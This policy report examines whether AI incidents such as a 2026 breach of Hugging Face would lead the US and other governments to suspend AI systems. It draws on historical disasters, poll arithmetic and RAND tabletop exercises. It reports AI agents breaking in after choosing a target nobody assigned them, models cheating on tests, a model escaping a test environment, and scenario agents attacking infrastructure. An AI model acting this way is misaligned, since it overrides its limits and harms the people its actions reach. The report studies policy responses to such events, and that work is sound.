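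AI rules could become a partisan issue even if they bind only a few companies and don't restrict most people's lives, as the lockdowns that people turned against did. A ban on gain-of-function research would also have affected only a few laboratories, but it still got caught up in the partisan argument over the virus's origin. The pandemic did eventually lead to a restriction, but five years late, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in May 2025. The order came from the side that had accepted one account of the cause, since Republicans were by then much more likely than Democrats to believe that the virus had come from a laboratory.

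COVID-19 is therefore good evidence that the response to a disaster can become politicised. It is weaker evidence that the same would be true of an AI incident, particularly if the developer admitted what had happened.

### When disasters brought countries together

Comparing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and recent epidemics suggests that five conditions helped warnings lead to international agreements: an institution both sides trusted already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests were reasonably aligned, and a solution was available.

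Chernobyl had nearly all of these. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive fallout reached much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet Union admitted to an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency had members on both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft treaties. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Governments agreed quickly partly because the treaties committed them to little and did not require them to close any reactors.

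Severity alone doesn't explain the difference between cases. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. The five conditions are only a rough guide. They overlap, and they come from a handful of famous events, so a different selection might have produced a different list.

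#### The ozone hole: a rule that lasted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The industry resisted regulation for a decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that created a forum for negotiation but set no limits on CFCs.

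In May 1985, two months after countries adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This warning shot came when diplomacy was already under way. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of ozone-depleting CFCs, supported international limits on them and said it could develop substitutes. President Ronald Reagan's administration was divided. Its interior secretary was widely mocked over reports that he had proposed hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz supported limits, and Reagan sided with him.

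Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two weeks before the release of results from the decisive research flights showing that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first version only froze and then halved the use of the main CFCs, but it included a procedure for tightening the limits, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out those CFCs. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of the substances it covers.

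The agreement survived changes of government and growing polarization in the United States. The Democratic-majority Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988, under a Republican president. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment on related gases 69 to 27, with many Republicans voting in favor.

AI lacks some of these advantages. Consumers barely noticed when refrigerators switched to a different gas, but no substitute offers the benefits of a more capable frontier model without the risk. The trade measures are a more useful precedent because they dealt with the objection that other countries would carry on regardless. The specialised chips that frontier training requires might give governments similar leverage over China and others.

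#### Three Mile Island: reform at home, no treaty abroad

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, faulty equipment and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. Conflicting official statements added to the fear, as did *The China Syndrome*, a film released 12 days earlier about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. The governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

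Abroad, the accident led to study visits and reviews but no new treaty. The harm was confined to the United States, and other governments saw the accident as an American failure that Americans could fix. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began sending safety teams to plants, but only in countries that invited them.

At home, the results depended on how demanding each remedy was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences while it studied the accident and resumed the following year. The House of Representatives rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits. Stricter training, better emergency planning and redesigned control rooms went ahead, and the industry set up its own inspection body within nine months. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could accept those reforms, because safer plants also helped the supporters' case. Orders for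 new reactors stopped, though they had been falling for years because of rising costs.

One emergency measure lasted much longer: the commission kept the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, shut until October 1985, more than six years after the accident. In a non-binding referendum in 1982, local residents voted overwhelmingly against restarting it. A shutdown can evidently outlast a national rally by years if a regulator already has the authority to impose it and the people nearby still feel threatened. An AI model has no nearby residents, so it is harder to say who would demand that it stay off.

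The American nuclear industry's inspection body also became a model for an international one after Chernobyl. A warning can therefore lead to an institution that becomes useful after the next disaster, even if it produces no treaty.

### The Hugging Face breach, condition by condition

The eight conditions that the sceptics propose can be applied to the breach, although the results below are a matter of judgement.

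| Condition | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Met | It happened |
| Early enough to act on | Probably met | Developers still controlled their systems afterwards |
| Visceral | Mostly not met | No injuries, and no public service went down |
| Sudden | Partly met | The news was abrupt, but the details took five weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised many officials, but few specialists |
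| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible |
| Causes a backlash against AI development | Partly met | Some leaders wanted a slowdown, others more AI for defence |
| A policy response is ready | Partly met | Bills existed, but no majority had formed behind one |

The time left is the least certain of these. Dario Amodei's September warning implies that the dangerous period would start between March and September 2027, which would leave the new Congress about two to eight months.

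The breach did worst on visceral impact, which the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 had. That attack never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped the flow of fuel as a precaution, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration had used its existing powers to issue its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. In 2015 hackers had cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was technically more impressive but is little known outside the security field. Disruption to daily life seems to impress people more than the sophistication of an attack.

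The breach was unexpected only to some audiences. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a natural result of two known facts, that AI models cheat on tests and that they have become excellent hackers. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier events that should have made the danger clear. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's model to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. An attacker then used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had broken out of a test environment, but the account was deep inside a 244-page document.

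The Mexican attack did far more measurable harm than the Hugging Face breach but got much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the later breach got more attention because it made a good story and because the companies themselves stressed its importance. This is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways. In Mexico a human attacker directed the AI, whereas the agents in July chose a target that nobody had given them. If the companies' emphasis did make the difference, the public's chance of noticing the next warning depends partly on firms that would harm their own interests by publicizing it.

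Reactions were mixed from the start. By 22 July, Fortune (2026) was asking whether the breach would finally lead to safety regulation. But Platformer reports that the incident also led the chipmaker Nvidia to launch an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Hugging Face had used an openly available AI model to investigate the attack, so people could also conclude that defenders need better AI, which leads to more development.

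When OpenAI disclosed the breach, legislation was further along than it usually is after a surprise. Roll Call reported that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft bill by 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which they drew from that draft, followed two days after the disclosure and would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Because work on the bill began before the disclosure, its timing is poor evidence that the breach caused it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place by the end of July, but the political conditions for passing them were not.

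### Where a divided public can break the chain

Polarization did little to hinder attribution in July, because OpenAI's admission made it hard for either party to deny that AI agents had broken in. If a developer concealed its role or didn't know about it, partisans could supply their own explanations. Democrats might suspect a reckless company with friends in the White House, while Republicans might suspect Chinese hackers. Once people had repeated one version for weeks, a technical report might change few minds, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests.

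People can agree that AI caused an incident but disagree about who is to blame. Security specialist Cris Thomas, quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026), pointed out that humans had designed OpenAI's test and lowered the guardrails. Media researcher Johannes Klingebiel noticed that the companies' statements seemed to blame the model, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. *The Hugging Face Incident* grants most of the mitigating facts but argues that they miss the point, because safety researchers had warned about an AI pursuing its task in ways nobody intended.

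The disagreement matters for policy as well as fairness, because each account supports a different remedy. Lawsuits and security standards may be enough if careless managers caused the breach, but the case for a shutdown power or a halt is stronger if the technology is hard to control even when managers are careful.

Blame did not follow party lines at first. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and called the breach "unprecedented and alarming", while the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing. When Trump blamed Democrats in September, many Republicans did not follow him. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. *Trump's AI Force, and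 the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a poll that week in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll later that month.

The American response stalled over the choice of remedy. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two House bills on shutdowns put different departments in charge, and a bill by Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have a third, the Energy Department, test advanced models.

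Republicans who accepted the danger could still prefer the mildest option. Roll Call reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Self-regulation often comes first after an accident, and supporters of tougher rules usually have to show that it has failed. OpenAI's policy was to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had suitable safeguards. When Platformer asked whether the model behind the breach qualified, the company didn't respond. A clear violation of such a promise would strengthen the case for a law more than another general warning would.

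A shock can also push policy in a direction that safety advocates would hate. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans demanded faster progress, and Congress greatly increased funding for science and education. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the moment after the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The supplement cites this as a reason for some hope, because a minor AI disaster might let prepared politicians ban superintelligence. But politicians who want to outpace China in AI are also prepared, and in 2026 they included the president and the speaker of the House.

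The Montreal Protocol lasted partly because it started with a modest limit that both parties could accept and gave producers of the substitutes a stake in keeping it. After Three Mile Island, a permanent regulator and an industry inspection body kept up pressure for safety once public attention had faded. An AI law that one party forced through after an incident would have fewer defenders, and the other party could campaign on repealing it.

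Starting modestly is therefore politically safer, and it is close to what most Americans chose in the polls that offered safeguards as an alternative to a ban. It is also slow. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs, and governments took almost three more years to agree to phase the chemicals out. If the AI executives' estimates of the danger are roughly right, a law that takes a decade to strengthen could be too late.

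## How might support divide in four kinds of AI incident?

A rough calculation suggests most Americans would support suspending the AI system responsible in the first week after almost any serious incident. Whether that majority would last three months depends mainly on whether people agree about the cause and on what the president says. Nobody has tested this directly, so the estimates below combine answers to other poll questions with assumptions.

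### A formula for total support

Total support is each group's share of the public multiplied by its support for the measure, added up:

> Total support = (Democrats' share × their support) + (independents' share × their support) + (Republicans' share × their support)

In 2025, according to Gallup, 47% of Americans were Democrats or leaned that way, 42% were Republicans or leaned that way, and 10% leaned towards neither party. The calculation counts the remaining 1% as independents.

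For a starting level of support, the AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch is useful because it gives results for all three groups: 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans. An actual order would have costs and opponents, so the example takes 20 points off each group, roughly the drop in that poll when proposals came with arguments against them. That leaves 68%, 66% and 63%, which gives:

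> (0.47 × 68) + (0.11 × 66) + (0.42 × 63) = 66%

The partisan gap is 5 points. It could widen if leaders in Congress demanded the suspension and President Trump opposed it. In Verasight's experiment, adding Bernie Sanders' name to a policy cut Republican support by 11 points. If Trump's opposition had the same effect on Republicans and no effect on anyone else, Republican support would fall to 52%. The gap would grow to 16 points, but total support would still be 61%.

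Support would then fade. George W. Bush's approval fell by about six points every three months after its peak in 2001, and support for a TikTok ban fell at a similar rate during 2023. If support for the order fell another six points in each group, it would be 46% among Republicans and 55% among the whole public. A majority of Americans could therefore still support the order when most Republicans no longer did.

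This example is illustrative, and the next table shows how much each assumption matters.

| What changes | First week | After three months | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 61% | 55% | 16 points |
| Trump stays neutral | 66% | 60% | 5 points |
| Trump's opposition costs 25 points among Republicans | 55% | 49% | 30 points |
| Support fades twice as fast | 61% | 49% | 16 points |
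| A real order costs 30 points instead of 20 | 51% | 45% | 16 points |
| Democrats are 49% of the public and Republicans 39% | 62% | 56% | 16 points |
| Trump gives the order, and Democrats lose 11 points instead | 61% | 55% | 6 points, with Republicans higher |

The party shares, 49% and 39%, change the total by only about half a point. They come from a later Gallup poll, which the website Electoral-vote.com reported in *Democrats Have a Large Lead in Party Identification* (2026). The assumed drop in support when an order is real matters far more, and it has the weakest evidence of any assumption.

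The 25-point loss is a guess at how much effect a cue from Trump's administration could have, based on its dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. In a February poll, 39% of Republicans who knew about the dispute thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. In March, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic, compared with 78% of Democrats. The polls asked different questions, so the administration's stance probably doesn't explain all of the 25-point difference among Republicans.

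Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 42% of the public, so every 10 points of support lost among them lowers the total by about 4. If 63% of them were in favour at first, Trump's opposition would have to lower their support by about 37 points to remove the national majority in the first week. After three months, about 23 points would be enough. Either drop might be harder to achieve than the formula implies, because people who only lean Republican may not follow him as closely. Without leaners, Republicans made up 25% of Americans in early 2026 (ABC News, 2026).

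### Whom would each party blame?

Research on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, suggests that partisans would blame different people for the same disaster. In an experiment, Malhotra and Kuo asked people which officials were to blame for the poor response, and varied whether they saw the officials' parties and job titles. When people saw the parties, they tended to blame officials from the opposing party. When they learned what each official was responsible for, they made more principled judgments. The survey had only 397 respondents and took place in May 2006, according to START (2006), a terrorism research consortium, so people had had months to absorb their party's account.

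Malhotra (2008) reported in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* that Democrats and Republicans changed their minds in the same direction when they saw officials' job titles. After an AI incident, a government could apply this finding by quickly publishing who had tested the system, who had connected it to critical services and who had the power to stop it.

With Trump in the White House, most Democrats would probably blame his administration for rejecting safety rules. Republicans would have more reason to blame the developer, a Democratic governor or a foreign government. From January 2027 they could also blame the Democratic majority in Congress.

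Democrats might be quicker to blame an AI company close to Trump than one he had fought. Their opinions of AI companies have worsened since 2024, when the two parties' views were about the same, while Republicans' opinions have improved (The Washington Times (2026)). Yet most Democrats sided with Anthropic when the Trump administration attacked it.

Trump would be unwise to assume he could shift the blame. After Hurricane Katrina, President Bush received most of the blame, and his attempts to pass it to state and city officials made matters worse, according to *Blame Management* (2010).

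People would also blame someone for the shutdown itself. *Policy Blame Game*, a study of COVID-19 rules on masks and businesses, found that the more people opposed a policy, the more they blamed the leader from the other party. If Trump and a Democratic Congress both backed a shutdown, Republicans who lost work might blame Congress while Democrats blamed Trump. Support from both parties would still help, because neither could easily campaign on having opposed the shutdown.

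### What experiments, forecasts and exercises show

No published survey experiment appears to have described an AI disaster and then asked people whether they would accept a shutdown. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, asked about AI risks only in general terms.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults about a real dispute in which the government wanted Anthropic to relax its limits on military use. In the poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, while 35% supported it. The government's demand was almost the opposite of a safety shutdown. The result suggests that support for emergency powers over AI companies depends heavily on what the government wants to do with them.

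Forecasters expect both serious incidents and government restrictions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

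The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The US government issued its order to Anthropic two days after the survey closed. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because the models were already public, but it shows how quickly a government can take a similar step.

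At a 2023 workshop organised by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Only five or six people answered a typical question.

Exercises give a better idea of how officials might decide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of RAND's 2025 "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants, who included current and former senior officials, had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

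In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. Those doubts were a bigger obstacle than political opposition. Participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether companies could switch them off selectively, or what economic damage would follow.

Participants in only two of the four exercises discussed how the public would react. They worried that people would panic or act on their own. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover. The public can hardly comply if officials haven't decided what they want households to do.

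Girven counted 52 such exercises at RAND, across nine scenarios, in about a year. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has also held two on AI incidents, which focused on how companies and officials share information (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). Exercises like these can reveal missing plans and equipment, but they can't show whether the public would tolerate what the players decide.

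### Estimates for the four incidents

The table gives estimated support for suspending the system involved or, if it is foreign, blocking it in the United States. The figures start from the 66% in the worked example and are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Incident | First week | After three months | Strongest measure likely to hold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained breach, no deaths | 55–65% | 45–60% | Suspending specific models | Moderate |
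| Days without power or payments, with AI clearly the cause | 65–75% | 55–70% | Withdrawing a widely used service | Moderate at first, low later |
| Mass deaths, with AI's role in dispute | 55–70% | 35–65% | Suspending the suspected system during an investigation | Low |
| Harm from a foreign system | 60–75% | 50–70% | Blocking that system at home | Low to moderate |

#### A contained breach with no deaths

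The high estimate assumes that Trump stays neutral and that support fades slowly. The low estimate assumes that support fades twice as fast and that his opposition lowers it by 25 points among Republicans.

Officials might not even agree that they faced an emergency. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

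A small bipartisan coalition in Congress would likely hold hearings and sponsor bills, as one did after the Hugging Face breach. From January 2027, Democrats and a few Republicans might pass rules on audits or incident reports, but probably not over a veto.

A suspension of one developer's newest models could last for months even if support fell below half. Withdrawing a popular chatbot would be much harder to defend. Confidence in this estimate is moderate. The breach is a recent precedent for the political response, but no government tested whether the public would support an order.

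#### Several days without power or payments

Forecasters most expect this kind of serious incident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes of a major harm event.

The estimates include an extra 10 points for harm that people have personally experienced. That number is a guess, but in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, just reading a pessimistic statement about AI raised demand for political intervention by almost 7 points. The low estimates again assume strong opposition from Trump, though he would find it harder to call the danger a hoax during a power outage.

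If Trump asked for emergency powers, large majorities in both parties would probably grant them, as in earlier crises. If he refused to ask, Democrats would need support from Republican legislators whose own voters had lost electricity. Republicans might prefer to blame the developer or the electricity company, but either explanation would still support switching the AI system off.

A government could probably take a widely used service offline for several weeks, along with similar models from other companies if investigators found the same fault in them. But people who had just lost power and payments might resent losing another service, so officials would have to show that keeping it offline prevented another blackout.

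A halt to frontier training is less likely to last. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Opponents would also soon cite competition with China. Confidence in this forecast is moderate for the first week, because the cause and harm would be obvious, and low after that.

#### Mass deaths, with AI's role in dispute

More deaths may not increase support for a shutdown if people disagree about whether AI caused them. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) based ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic. In a real pandemic like this, some people would blame the AI model and others would blame the people who made or released the virus.

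The high estimates assume that most people accept that AI played a part and that Trump's opposition has a small effect. The low estimate for the first week assumes that the deaths don't raise support and that support falls by 25 points among Republicans. That loss could reach 40 points by the third month as people became more committed to their party's explanation. If support also faded rapidly, it would then be 11% among Republicans, close to the 14% who sided with Anthropic in March 2026.

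The cause of an incident affects the response as well as public opinion. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and they considered those responses incompatible. If trained officials with the same briefing could not choose a response without knowing the cause, politicians with different theories about the cause would be even less likely to agree on one.

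Members of both parties would probably support help for victims and an investigation, but any new AI restrictions would depend mostly on Democratic votes and could face a veto. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislators, found early bipartisan support for AI policy but lists competing definitions of the problem as one thing that could make the issue partisan. A dispute about whether the problem was AI, terrorism or a careless laboratory would be an example.

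Suspending the suspected system during the investigation is the measure most likely to keep public support, because people can accept it before they agree on the cause. Officials could combine it with measures that make sense whatever the cause. In RAND's exercises, these included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. Confidence in this estimate is low because it depends heavily on which explanation people believe, and an independent finding could change that within days.

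#### Harm from a foreign system

Restricting a foreign AI system would probably attract the broadest coalition in Congress, since no member would be defending a developer with American workers and voters. Large majorities of both parties voted to force the sale of TikTok in 2024, although no one had shown it had caused a disaster. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries. Export controls are a different policy, but the result suggests that a foreign threat would make Republicans more willing to restrict AI.

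The high estimates are for cases in which the harm is visible and there is no serious opposition from party leaders. The low estimates are for cases in which most of the harm happens abroad and Democratic support falls by 11 points because Trump gives the order.

The parties could agree on blocking the system but not on what to do next. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Fear of falling behind could also make officials impatient with legislators. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that, in another RAND exercise, participants who thought the first country to build an extremely capable AI would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass normal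 government procedures.

A US block on the system could last for months if few Americans used it. If the system was popular, support for the block could fall, as it did for the TikTok ban. The United States would be unlikely to halt its own frontier training, because politicians could argue that the country needed better AI to defend itself. Confidence is low to moderate, because the TikTok law is a useful precedent for how Congress might act but a poor one for a system that has already caused serious harm.

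In Europe, the foreign system might be American. After the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch far-right politician Geert Wilders both called for Europe to depend less on foreign AI (AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026)). A European government that blocked an American model after an accident might therefore find support across much of the political spectrum.

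The government would have a harder choice if the model came from a company it had funded. In the exercises by Shamir and colleagues, the government had publicly backed the developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Officials also depended on the developer's own assessment of how dangerous its model was.
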